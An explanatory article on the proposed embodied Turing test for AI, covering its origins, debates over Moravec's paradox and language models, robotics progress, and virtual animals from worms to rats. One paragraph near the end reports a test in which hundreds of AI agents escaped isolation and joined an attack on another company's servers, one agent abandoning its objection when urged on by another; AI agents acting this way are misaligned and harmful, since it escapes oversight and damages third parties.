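# The embodied Turing test for artificial intelligence

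## What the embodied Turing test is and who proposed it

The embodied Turing test is a proposed standard for artificial intelligence (AI). An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species it copies. Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed the test in their 2023 Nature Communications paper, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. In their examples, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Each species has its own abilities and therefore its own test, and they envisaged a series of tests from worms to primates. In 2023 they thought no AI system was close to passing.

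The name comes from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. If the judge cannot tell, the machine passes. Turing wanted a testable replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. He hid the players to separate a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, because he saw no reason to penalize a machine for lacking a human body.

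Zador and colleagues object to where that line falls. In their view the game rests on a belief that language is the pinnacle of human intelligence, so it never probes the perceptual and motor abilities that people share with other animals. Elsewhere in the article they quote the AI pioneer Hans Moravec, for whom abstract thought was a recent trick that rests on much older skills of perceiving and moving. A machine could win at conversation, or at chess, and still be unable to fetch the chess set from the shelf, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. They also suspected that fluent programs did well partly because people so readily credit a conversation partner with intelligence. (A lifelike beaver might fool its judges in much the same way.)

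### What a candidate consists of

Most candidates so far are virtual animals, simulated bodies moved by an artificial controller. The body model describes the skeleton, the joints and their limits, the muscles or motors that pull on them, and the sensors. A physics simulator, such as the widely used MuJoCo, calculates how the body moves under gravity, friction and contact with the ground. The controller, usually a neural network, turns sensor readings into commands for the muscles or motors. The simulator sends the current readings to the controller, receives its commands, advances the body by a small fraction of a second, and repeats the cycle.

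In reinforcement learning, the controller learns which commands to give by trial and error, to increase a numerical reward, such as one for moving forward quickly. A controller rewarded only for speed may settle on a gait no animal uses, which is a drawback for this test. Imitation learning addresses this by training the controller to reproduce recorded movements of real animals. Some researchers also build in a connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the fruit fly's connectome has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but they caution that such a map does not produce behaviour without physiological data and a good body to control.

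The body matters because its physical structure helps control movement. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus who helped build a virtual fly, calls this "mechanical intelligence" in Axios' *What real bodies can show artificial minds* (2024). Tendons that store and release energy, for example, leave the nervous system with less to control.

Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that getting even a simple simulated agent to walk had been surprisingly hard, and that if his group changed a trained agent's body by 10% or 20%, its control broke down. Dog brains can handle much larger differences between bodies. A Great Dane weighs perhaps a hundred times as much as a Chihuahua, yet the two can interbreed, so nearly the same genetic instructions must build a brain that can learn to control either body. Another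 difficulty is moving a controller from the simulator into a physical robot, known as the sim-to-real problem, which Zador described in 2024 as basically unsolved.

### What the authors think all animals can do

Zador and colleagues argue that animals with very different skills, such as beavers and squirrels, share the core abilities to engage with their environments, behave flexibly and compute efficiently.

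The authors use "engagement" to mean moving around and acting on the world with a purpose. They judged robotics in 2023 to be far behind animals at this, even in simulation, and thought nervous systems could supply design ideas. One is partial autonomy, in which low-level modules keep working semi-independently when higher levels send no instructions. Another is amortized control, in which an animal first produces a movement by slow planning, then gradually hands it over to a fast, reflex-like system.

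Flexibility means coping with situations the animal has never met. The paper contrasts this with AI systems of the 2010s that learned video games such as *Breakout* from pixels and scores. These systems outplayed people, but a small change to the rules, or to a few pixels, could ruin their play. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that swerves around an empty plastic bag, whatever the danger, because it has no idea what a plastic bag is. Animals avoid such failures, the paper argues, because evolution and development let them be born with most of the skills they need or learn them from limited experience.

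The human brain uses about 20 watts of power. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for some 5,700 years. By 2026, Zador and colleagues put the figure for a frontier model at around fifty times as much. The brain uses so little energy partly because its neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and send them sparingly. Each spike takes energy, but a typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second.

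Energy efficiency is a good reason to study brains, but a test of behaviour alone does not measure it. A judge who watches an artificial beaver build a dam cannot tell how much energy it uses, so a controller that needed a warehouse full of chips could still pass. Judges can check flexibility, though, provided they put the beaver in a stream it has not seen before.

### From the white paper to the article

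Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State and a prominent advocate of NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to understand brains. He credits a colleague, Cat Donaldson, with persuading him to adopt the term "NeuroAI" around 2019, when he was writing funding proposals and had only clumsier phrases for the idea. The test dates back to the 2020 meeting of NAISys, a conference series on neuroscience and AI. Zador, Richards and colleagues published the proposal in October 2022 as *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper addressed largely to American funders. The journal article followed in March 2023 with the same 27 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

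Zador conceived the project and wrote the first draft. Sean Escola, listed fourth on the white paper, is joint first author of the article and one of four people who edited it extensively. Escola, a psychiatrist and computational neuroscientist, ran a laboratory at Columbia University until 2024 and co-founded Herophilus, a drug-discovery company that sold its technology to Genentech in 2023. Escola (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, also claims to have co-founded Fauna Robotics, a humanoid robot maker that Amazon bought in 2026. However, The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) names Rob Cochran and Josh Merel as the founders. Escola is now chief neuroscientist and venture partner at the technology company Protocol Labs, according to Deep Tech Week's *Sean Escola*.

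The two versions share much of their wording but differ on the Turing test. In 2022 the authors wrote that no AI system had passed it. Five months later they credited large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, with "substantial progress" towards passing it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, though the authors cite the 2020 GPT-3 paper there. In 2025 Jones and colleagues reported that people could not distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge centre for AI research, notes that the field largely abandoned the test as a benchmark years ago.

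The article also makes stronger claims than the white paper about what success with animals would mean. The white paper predicts that once AI matches the perceptual and motor abilities of rats, mice and monkeys, the remaining step to human-level intelligence will be "considerably smaller". The article adds that such work could achieve most of what general AI requires, and that adapting a system from one species to another, even to humans, "may be straightforward". It supports this only briefly, on the grounds that species share core skills and that evolution adapts those skills quickly to new environments.

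The most useful additions in the 2023 text concern data and standardisation. In 2022 Zador and colleagues had said little more than that researchers could work with virtual animals and standardise the challenges. The 2023 text lists the materials laboratories now had. These included recordings covering much of a species' ethogram, the catalogue of behaviours it shows, and new methods of tracking movement in three dimensions were adding to those recordings. There were also body models with muscles and tendons, fast open-source simulators, and recordings from several brain regions at once in behaving animals. The text proposed that funders and large organisations such as the Allen Institute promote common programming interfaces and competitions to turn these materials into comparable tests. It cited RoboCup, the robot football tournament, and the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings as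 precedents.

### Earlier proposals

The idea of testing intelligence through a body had forerunners, which the article acknowledges but the white paper does not cite. The article cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 for building simple but complete creatures that act in the real world, and for adding abilities layer by layer. Around the same time, Jean-Arcady Meyer and Stewart Wilson edited the proceedings of the first conference on "animats", artificial animals in software or hardware. Rolf Pfeifer, with different co-authors, wrote two books on how the body shapes intelligence. The closest in name is Charles Ortiz's 2016 proposal for a physically embodied Turing test. Ortiz observed that Turing's game covered language and reasoning but left out perception and action, and he wanted one test to cover all four together.

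The list omits the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had proposed a Total Turing Test by 1991. It requires a robot to match everything people can do, both with words and with physical objects. Harnad proposed it because a program that only manipulates symbols, he argued, has nothing to connect them to the things they stand for, whereas a robot that can pick out and handle those things does. The omission is a little surprising, since Zador and colleagues make a similar complaint that language models lack grounding in real-world experience.

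The 2023 article mostly adds a practical starting point to these proposals. Harnad's standard is a whole human being, so there is no obvious place to begin. A species-by-species test lets researchers start with a worm, whose behaviour they can record in detail, and work up to more complex animals. *Researchers Explore How to Make AI More Human* (Kish, 2021) describes a project at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities that was already looking to animal thinking for ways to improve AI.

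### What the authors asked for

Zador and colleagues also used the article to ask for funding. They wanted a new generation of researchers equally skilled in neuroscience and engineering, and suggested that the lack of such people may explain why decades passed between David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the cat's visual system and the image-recognition networks those discoveries inspired. They wanted support for basic theoretical and experimental research into how billions of neurons of about a thousand types produce intelligence together. They also wanted a shared computing platform, which they compared to a particle accelerator or a large telescope, on which many groups could develop and test virtual animals. Training a single network to control a single body could take days on specialised hardware, and the plan called for a large number of agents over many generations.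 They complained that existing American programmes paid separate groups to pursue separate questions.

Zador told Middlebrooks in 2024 that the article had met no real pushback because people who thought the programme was a waste of time ignored it. He guessed that fewer than 1% of those attending NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, cared whether neuroscience could still contribute to AI.

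The proposed accelerator-like facility, if a funder has since built it, is not in common use across the field. In 2026, after a workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation the previous August, Zador and colleagues were still asking for cross-trained researchers and listed shared platforms and standards among the things NeuroAI lacks. They wrote that incompatible simulation frameworks lead groups to duplicate one another's work. Many separate tools exist. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that join nervous systems to bodies, lists Brax for simulating physics, Jaxley for simulating neurons and MyoSuite for the human body, among others. In September 2024 the Simons Foundation's neuroscience programme was reviewing an application from Escola for $250,000 a year over ten years, a budget on the scale of a laboratory rather than a telescope, to study movement through realistic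 simulation of brain and body.

Competitions have come closer to the proposed test. The 2025 NeurIPS conference hosted Mouse vs. AI, a visual foraging contest with one track for robustness to visual changes and another for how well the agent's network predicts neural activity. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026), an account of winning entries, reports that a small two-layer network did best on robustness, while predicting neural activity required a much deeper one. The contest compares AI with an animal, but only on one kind of behaviour, which is a small part of what a mouse does.

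The organisers of a 2026 robot contest also call it a "Turing Test" for embodied AI, but with a different aim, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *ATEC2026 Launches as the “Turing Test” for Embodied AI* (2026). Entrants try to show that their legged robots with arms can cope with unpredictable surroundings outside the laboratory, and nobody compares the robots with an animal.

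## The argument from Moravec's paradox and the limits of language models

Zador and colleagues chose animals as the standard because of Hans Moravec's argument about evolution. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He reasoned that people see and move superbly, and hardly notice doing so, because these skills have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought, "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", rests on those older skills. Moravec believed such thinking was not very difficult in itself and only seems so because people have had little time to get good at it.

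The authors' conclusion that matching animals is most of the work towards general AI depends on three claims: that sensorimotor skill is hard for machines, that abstract thought depends on it, and that a machine with an animal's skills would be most of the way to having a person's. The first claim could be true and the other two false. Suppose walking is very hard to engineer, mathematics is fairly easy, and neither depends on the other. Building a robot with a squirrel's skills would then be an achievement, but it would not bring us closer to a machine that can do mathematics.

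### How hard movement still is for machines

In 2023 Zador and colleagues wrote that no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young, and that AI could not compete with the sensorimotor abilities of a four-year-old. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 paper that shares three authors with the 2023 article, Zador and colleagues write that AI passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. They add that no system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help. They argue that physical action is hard because it requires continuous, real-time control from noisy and partial sensor readings, with unfamiliar objects and no chance to start again. However, they acknowledge that legged robots now walk on natural terrain with skills they learned in training, and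 that controllers trained by reinforcement learning race drones at champion level.

The latest draft of that paper dates from 1 October 2026, when robot control was starting to improve very quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on 3 September. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The painting was astonishingly good after five iterations, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that by late November language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for the purpose. Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best controller completes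 at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Robots are still slow, though, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. A model practises each task five times, then attempts it in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The changes of scene make this a fair test of flexibility, but the model's network stays the same throughout, and everything it learned from practice is in its notes and code. Zador and colleagues regard the use of stored documents as a workaround for a system that cannot learn from experience. In a test of behaviour,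 this limitation matters only if it affects what the robot does.

The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a real two-armed robot, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The model attempted each of 16 tasks 30 times. The tasks included tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl and pulling a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, a version of a task psychologists give to infants and animals. The average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts.

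Google DeepMind announced a much higher figure in November 2026, 96% success, for a humanoid running its models to pick and pack car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. That reliability is valuable in industry, but a production line repeats much the same task, while a foraging animal must first find its task.

Robots also tend to get their skills from people. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoids told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. A person operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. These tasks therefore did not require an animal's sense of touch, although Zador and colleagues attribute much of human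 dexterity to the fingertip, which has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Animals, however, can learn physical skills without this kind of expert guidance, as squirrels do when they learn to jump.

Before Astra's release, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but succeeded at real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. In the second case, the controller does the part that Moravec considered hard. Speed is another obstacle. The human reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, whereas *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by an MIT researcher, lists long delays between commands because the models respond slowly and the internet adds lag. Its author suspects that engineers will overcome this.

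Movement is therefore still harder for machines than conversation, and no robot in these tests comes near the range of things an animal does in a day. The gap is closing faster than the 2023 article suggests. Playground calculates that if the pace since September held, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, although three months is a short period on which to base that projection.

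### What language models learned without a body

In their 2023 article, Zador and colleagues predicted that a machine without a body would lack causal reasoning and physical common sense. They wrote that language models struggled with both because they had no grounding in real-world experience. The 2022 white paper had explained in more detail that these models get a word's meaning only from the words that appear with it. The 2023 article criticized other systems, mainly game-playing programs and self-driving cars, as brittle. It also reported that a growing number of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would fix these faults.

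Zador has since abandoned part of this argument. He told Middlebrooks in 2024 that until the week he first used ChatGPT, he had insisted to people at Google and DeepMind who were already using such models that a language model without grounding could never be any good. "Yes, I was wrong," he said. His favourite trick question was what is wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 got it wrong, but GPT-4 could explain the problem at length. Zador concluded that language is in some sense a closed system, much as adding or multiplying whole numbers gives only whole numbers. A model can answer almost any question put in words with more words, without having to check anything outside language.

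Mathematics is a harder case for the claim that abstract thought needs a body. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The systems that produced this very advanced abstract work had no experience of handling objects. The result fits Moravec's suspicion that abstract thought is not difficult in itself, but it is hard to reconcile with his other idea, that reasoning works only when sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

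A defender can reply that the models get their grounding second-hand, from text by people with bodies, whose descriptions of dropping, lifting and spilling convey a good deal of physical experience. This is plausible and would explain the answer about spaghetti. But it weakens the case for starting with animals. If a machine can get enough grounding for mathematics this way, its builders don't first need to match the abilities of a worm or a mouse, at least for that purpose.

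A language model's grasp of a word may still be thinner than a person's. Zador and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that a child who learns the word "heavy" has spent months picking things up, whereas a language model has only the statistics of the word's use. They now grant that models are impressively robust within language and solve open problems in mathematics, but they say AI is still brittle outside language, in driving, factories and robot hands. They also note that the human brain's language network is anatomically separate from the systems for other kinds of thinking, which they take as a warning that language is a small part of intelligence. It may well be, but the separation also makes it less surprising that a machine could be good at language and bad at everything else. Roboticists at Brown University go further in *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), where they call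 language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and deny that they are truly intelligent.

Video models allow a more direct check, since they learn from footage of the physical world but have no body. Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, gave such models a photograph of a robot and an instruction, and had them generate a video of the robot carrying it out. A second network, trained only on recordings of real robots, then translated the video into commands, which a real robot executed. Across nine tasks, most models' success rate was close to 0%. The best model, WoW, reached 40.74%. A video can look right to a person but show a movement that no robot arm can make, or leave out the moment when the gripper closes.

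The translating network may have caused some of those failures, because it had been trained only on real footage and could misread an artificial video that was physically sound. But the models also did poorly on measures that did not involve this network, with a score of only 17.27 for planning long tasks. The study dates from January 2026, well before the autumn's gains in robot control, but it is still good evidence that learning from video, at least as those models did it, prepares a model poorly for acting in the world.

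### Whether the last step is a small one

The claim that human intelligence is only a short step beyond animal skill rests mainly on when language evolved. Zador told Middlebrooks that language arrived in the last few hundred thousand years, or the last million at most, of 500 million years of evolution. Language has therefore existed for at most one five-hundredth of that time. He added that people have very little that is new compared with their ancestors.

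But the time evolution took is a poor guide to how hard something is to engineer. For nearly all of those 499 million years, no animal would have left more offspring by being able to do algebra, so there was no selection for it. Squirrels and chimpanzees have as long a sensorimotor ancestry as people do, and neither has taken the supposedly small step to mathematics. Engineers have gone in the opposite order, building systems that can write proofs before robots that can wash dishes. The autumn's robot results even suggest that abstract learning gives some help with physical skills, since models that learned largely from text and images now outperform specialised robot controllers, although often with a trained controller beneath them.

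Zador and colleagues' best evidence that physical skills help higher-level thinking comes from child development. Infants first watch, then learn what their own actions cause, then experiment, and Zador and colleagues propose the same sequence as a curriculum for machines. In 2023 they also suggested that the circuitry of low-level movement might improve higher-level planning, though they called this speculation. Nobody can test the idea properly until someone builds a machine with an animal's full competence.

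A weaker version of the claim, that a complete AI needs sensorimotor skill, follows from Zador's definition of artificial intelligence as the ability to do anything a person can do, since people can do physical tasks such as clearing tables. But the definition doesn't establish how much of the total work such skill makes up.

### What the energy comparison leaves out

The authors also think brains use energy far more efficiently than AI. They say the energy used to train GPT-3 could run a brain for 5,700 years, but this compares the energy needed to make one thing with the energy needed to run another. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as about 190 brains use in that time. That is still a lot for one model, but a trained model can serve a great many people at once, while a brain mostly serves one person.

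The larger omission is evolution. A newborn's brain already has much of its structure, which the 2026 paper describes as the result of uncountable "training" trials over evolutionary history. A fair estimate of the energy needed to produce a brain would include the energy used by all those ancestors. Comparisons of training data have the same problem. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, whereas a language model needs more or less the whole internet, but evolution has already shaped the child's visual system.

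Zador's partial answer is that evolution can pass on only a little, because the genome is too small to list the brain's connections and can only encode compact rules for growing them. He told Middlebrooks that his group had compressed image-recognition networks by factors of 100 to 1,000, and that the compressed versions performed almost as well straight away. A small set of inherited rules can evidently carry a lot of skill, but finding out what those rules should be still takes training.

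### Birds and planes

The usual objection to the programme is that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that some aeronautical engineers still do. They also argue that whether to study birds depends on the goal. A plane beats a bird on speed, range and cargo, just as a computer beats a person at finding prime numbers, but planes aren't expected to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch. Anyone who wanted to build a machine that could do that would have to look closely at how birds do it. By the same argument, AI researchers want human-level intelligence, so they should look closely at brains.

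The answer about goals is the better one, but it works only where the goal is to do things the animal's way. Zador says he wants a robot that washes his dishes. A dishwasher already does most of this and resembles no animal. The case for copying humans is much stronger for the remaining work of clearing the table and loading the machine, because the kitchen is designed for human hands, but it looks weak for proving theorems.

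In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray argues that, historically, engineers have usually solved the hard problems first and neuroscientists have then used their progress. The standard counterexample to this is convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems inspired by the visual cortex, which Zador admits NeuroAI's advocates cite so often that it is annoying. In 2024 Zador called the transformer, the design behind today's language models, almost a counterexample to NeuroAI, because it looks very little like anything he expects to find in a brain and owes its success to how well it suits current chips. Yet the 2026 paper, with Zador as its first author, lists the transformer's attention mechanism among neuroscience's contributions to AI. These claims can both be true if the inspiration was loose, but loose inspiration is a weak justification for research funding.

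### What the co-authors say now

No one who signed the 2023 paper appears to have renounced the programme, but their emphasis has shifted. Blake Richards, who also signed the 2026 paper, wrote in a March 2025 post shared by Escola that neuroscience should accept the "bitter lesson". This is the AI researcher Richard Sutton's name for the finding that general methods with more computing power and data tend to beat methods built on human insight. Critics of neuroscience within AI often cite this lesson to argue that their field can do without neuroscience. Richards and Eva Dyer instead conclude that neuroscientists should themselves train large models on large amounts of data.

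In December 2024, Escola liked a definition of NeuroAI as "intelligence science writ large", though he noted it was not the one he had usually favoured. Yann LeCun's main contribution to the discussion is his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns to predict future states of the world in an abstract form instead of predicting every pixel or word. Zador and colleagues cite it as a match for their view that brains learn by prediction. In a caption to *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the co-author David Sussillo, The Transmitter expects AI to help neuroscience in the short term and neuroscience to help AI in the long term.

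Zador has become more interested in what animals want than in how they move. In 2024 he called this the most fundamental question that biology might help answer. Engineers who want a system to pursue several goals usually add them together with fixed weights, which he considers brittle. A hungry animal puts food first, but its priorities change when a predator appears, and it runs.

Zador returned to the subject in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, October 2026), after a test in which about 700 OpenAI agents escaped their isolation and joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent had written that they should not do unauthorised harm, but it went back to work when another urged it on. Zador says a system knows an action is harmful if that fact is represented somewhere inside it, and cares if the fact changes what it does. By that definition, the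 agents knew their actions were harmful but did not care. In animals, a few basic drives keep control of a much larger cognitive system, and he thinks AI safety researchers should learn from how they do it.

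## Virtual animals from worms to primates

Zador and colleagues proposed a series of tests of increasing difficulty that roughly follows the order in which skills evolved. Goal-directed movement comes first, because almost all animals move towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as predators. More sophisticated skills build on it. These include combining sight and smell to tell food from threats, finding the way back to a place visited before, weighing a possible reward against a possible danger, and handling objects precisely.

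The proposed species are worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, all of which neuroscientists already study in the laboratory. Existing data on how these animals behave and how their bodies work would let researchers define exactly what an artificial version has to match. Knowledge of their nervous systems would also let designers build some structure into a controller instead of leaving everything to training.

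The order of skills doesn't exactly match the order of species, because even worms have most of these skills to some extent, according to the paper that proposed the test. A virtual worm that only crawls towards food is therefore far from passing the test for worms. Different groups are working on all five kinds of animal at once, without waiting for a finished virtual worm.

The original proposal also suggested that a system that faithfully reproduced one species might be easy to adapt to others. So far, mainly the method has carried over. Researchers have trained networks to copy the recorded movements of flies and rats in the same physics simulator, but each animal needed its own body model, recordings and training.

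Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the claim in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*. They had already designed a controller for a simplified four-legged body with 12 powered degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. On a realistic rat body with 38, that design scored far below one they had substantially extended for the rat. The simple body did not represent a real species, so the result does not refute the claim, but it suggests that "straightforward" was optimistic.

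### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and scientists have mapped its whole connectome. In December 2024 Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model of the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a soft body made of 3,341 tetrahedra, with 96 muscles in four groups of 24, moving through a simulated fluid. The team modelled each neuron in several parts to reflect how signals travel through its branches. They then adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the network's electrical properties matched measurements from real worms.

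The simulation runs as a loop in which the concentration of food around the worm affects its sensory neurons, the network contracts the muscles, and the worm moves to a place where the concentration is different. It moves towards the food much as a real worm does. The team can also alter individual connections in the network and see how the movement changes.

The model's senses are simplified, and its developers acknowledge that more complex responses and behaviours will need further work. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* presents a separate 2025 model, built to study the rhythm of crawling forwards, with an even simpler body of 13 rigid rods joined by 12 pairs of muscles. Real worms also mate and lay eggs, so both models cover only a small part of the animal's ethogram.

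### The fly

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fruit fly in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They took real flies apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope, and reassembled them in software as 67 rigid parts with 102 degrees of freedom. They weighed 52 females to calculate each part's mass, and gave the virtual fly's feet an adjustable grip so it could climb steep slopes.

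Simulating the air was harder, because the wings beat about 200 times a second and accurately simulating the turbulence around them would take too long. The team instead used an approximate formula for the forces on the wings and tuned it until the fly hovered steadily. Even then, simulating 10 milliseconds of flight took more than 400 milliseconds on a single processor core.

The flight controller uses a neural network to make small corrections to a fixed wing-beat pattern. The team trained the network on 216 recorded flights, about 43 seconds in total. The recordings came from a larger species of fruit fly, because no better data on free flight existed. On 56 flights not used in training, the virtual fly had a median position error of 0.25 millimetres, about a twelfth of its body length.

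The training rewarded the network for following the real fly's path and orientation, not for copying the recorded wing angles. The virtual fly's wing movements were still similar to the real fly's, which is better evidence of realism than if the network had been trained to copy them. However, real flies changed their wing-beat rate by up to 40 beats per second during manoeuvres, while the virtual fly changed its rate by about 10 at most.

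A second network learned to walk from about an hour of recordings. Like a real fly, it keeps more feet on the ground when it walks slowly, an average of 3.9 at one centimetre per second and 3.1 at four. However, it adjusts the stride of its front legs more when turning left than right, which real flies don't do.

At every step, both networks need a command that specifies how the body's position and orientation should change. In the imitation tests, that command came from a real fly's path. The small errors therefore show how well the virtual fly moves, but they don't measure whether it would select a path like a real fly's.

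Vaxenburg and colleagues added some control of this kind with another network, which takes input from two eyes of 32 by 32 pixels and sends commands to the flight controller. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to hold its height over bumpy ground and to follow a winding trench without hitting the walls. The researchers still set the target speed and height. The simulated fly's wings are folded and switched off when it walks, and its legs are frozen when it flies, so it cannot take off or land. The body has no muscles, and neither the walking controller nor the flight controller uses the fly's connectome.

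NeuroMechFly v2, which Wang-Chen and colleagues published in 2024, makes more use of sensory input. It pairs hand-designed rules for walking with a trained network that makes higher-level decisions. According to *The embodied brain*, a review by two of the model's developers, the virtual fly combines sight and smell to navigate around obstacles on uneven ground. In another simulation, one virtual fly chases another using a visual system based on the real fly connectome.

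### Flies with a simulated brain

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Its video shows the simulated brain steering NeuroMechFly's body. The fly follows a taste trail towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly whose brain is an existing model, wired according to the fly's connectome. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Contact with sugar activates the model's taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

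In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a few of them, including two for steering and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs, so the simulated brain is not what makes the walking look real. Eon fairly compares this approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

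Eon acknowledges other gaps. It calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behavior. The brain model can activate neurons that trigger escape, but the team has not yet connected escape to the body. The model also largely lacks internal states such as hunger, which change how a real fly responds to the same food.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the 2025 fly body, said a random network connected in the same way might also produce a walking fly. Another group had just trained a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

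The connectome does help explain when Eon's fly eats or grooms itself, though not how it moves its legs. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues showed that a brain model built from the connectome, before it had a body, could link sensory signals to feeding and grooming.

The next connectome seemed to supply part of what was missing, because it covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. After the Janelia research campus released it, people posted videos of the fly's brain running *Doom*, controlling a robot and playing the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

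The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these videos. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he reports that most of the demonstrations whose code he found do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player, by its creator's account, was overtrained on a single track and could not play others, so it made little use of its visual input. Mineault writes that the connectome is "beside the point" in other projects, which put a very flexible trained network on top of it or ran the training through the connectome itself.

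A connectome is hard to simulate because it records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong or fast those synapses are, or how each neuron responds electrically. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their 2024 model the same properties and multiplied all the synapse counts by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Remarkably, this crude model still produces some recognizable responses. Mineault considers a complete loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

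### The fish

A virtual fish is difficult to build because the simulator has to calculate how the water and the body push on each other. The zebrafish models in *The embodied brain* each focus on a few behaviours. Roussel and colleagues (2021) modelled the circuits of young zebrafish at successive stages of development and reproduced the swimming patterns that appear at each stage. Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated how the fish moves in response to what it sees, and Ravel and colleagues (2025) simulated escape swimming in water of different viscosities.

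Keller and colleagues (2025) developed agents that learn from a general internal motivation inspired by animal behaviour, without a separate reward for each task. This addresses a weakness of the virtual fly, whose goals come from its researchers. To pass the embodied Turing test, a virtual fish would have to choose when to swim as well as swim convincingly.

### Rats and mice

The virtual rat began with a body that Merel and colleagues built in 2019 from measurements of real rats. It had realistic proportions and weight but no muscles. Its controller, a network with memory, learned to cross gaps and forage in a maze using vision, but the virtual rat moved less naturally than a real one.

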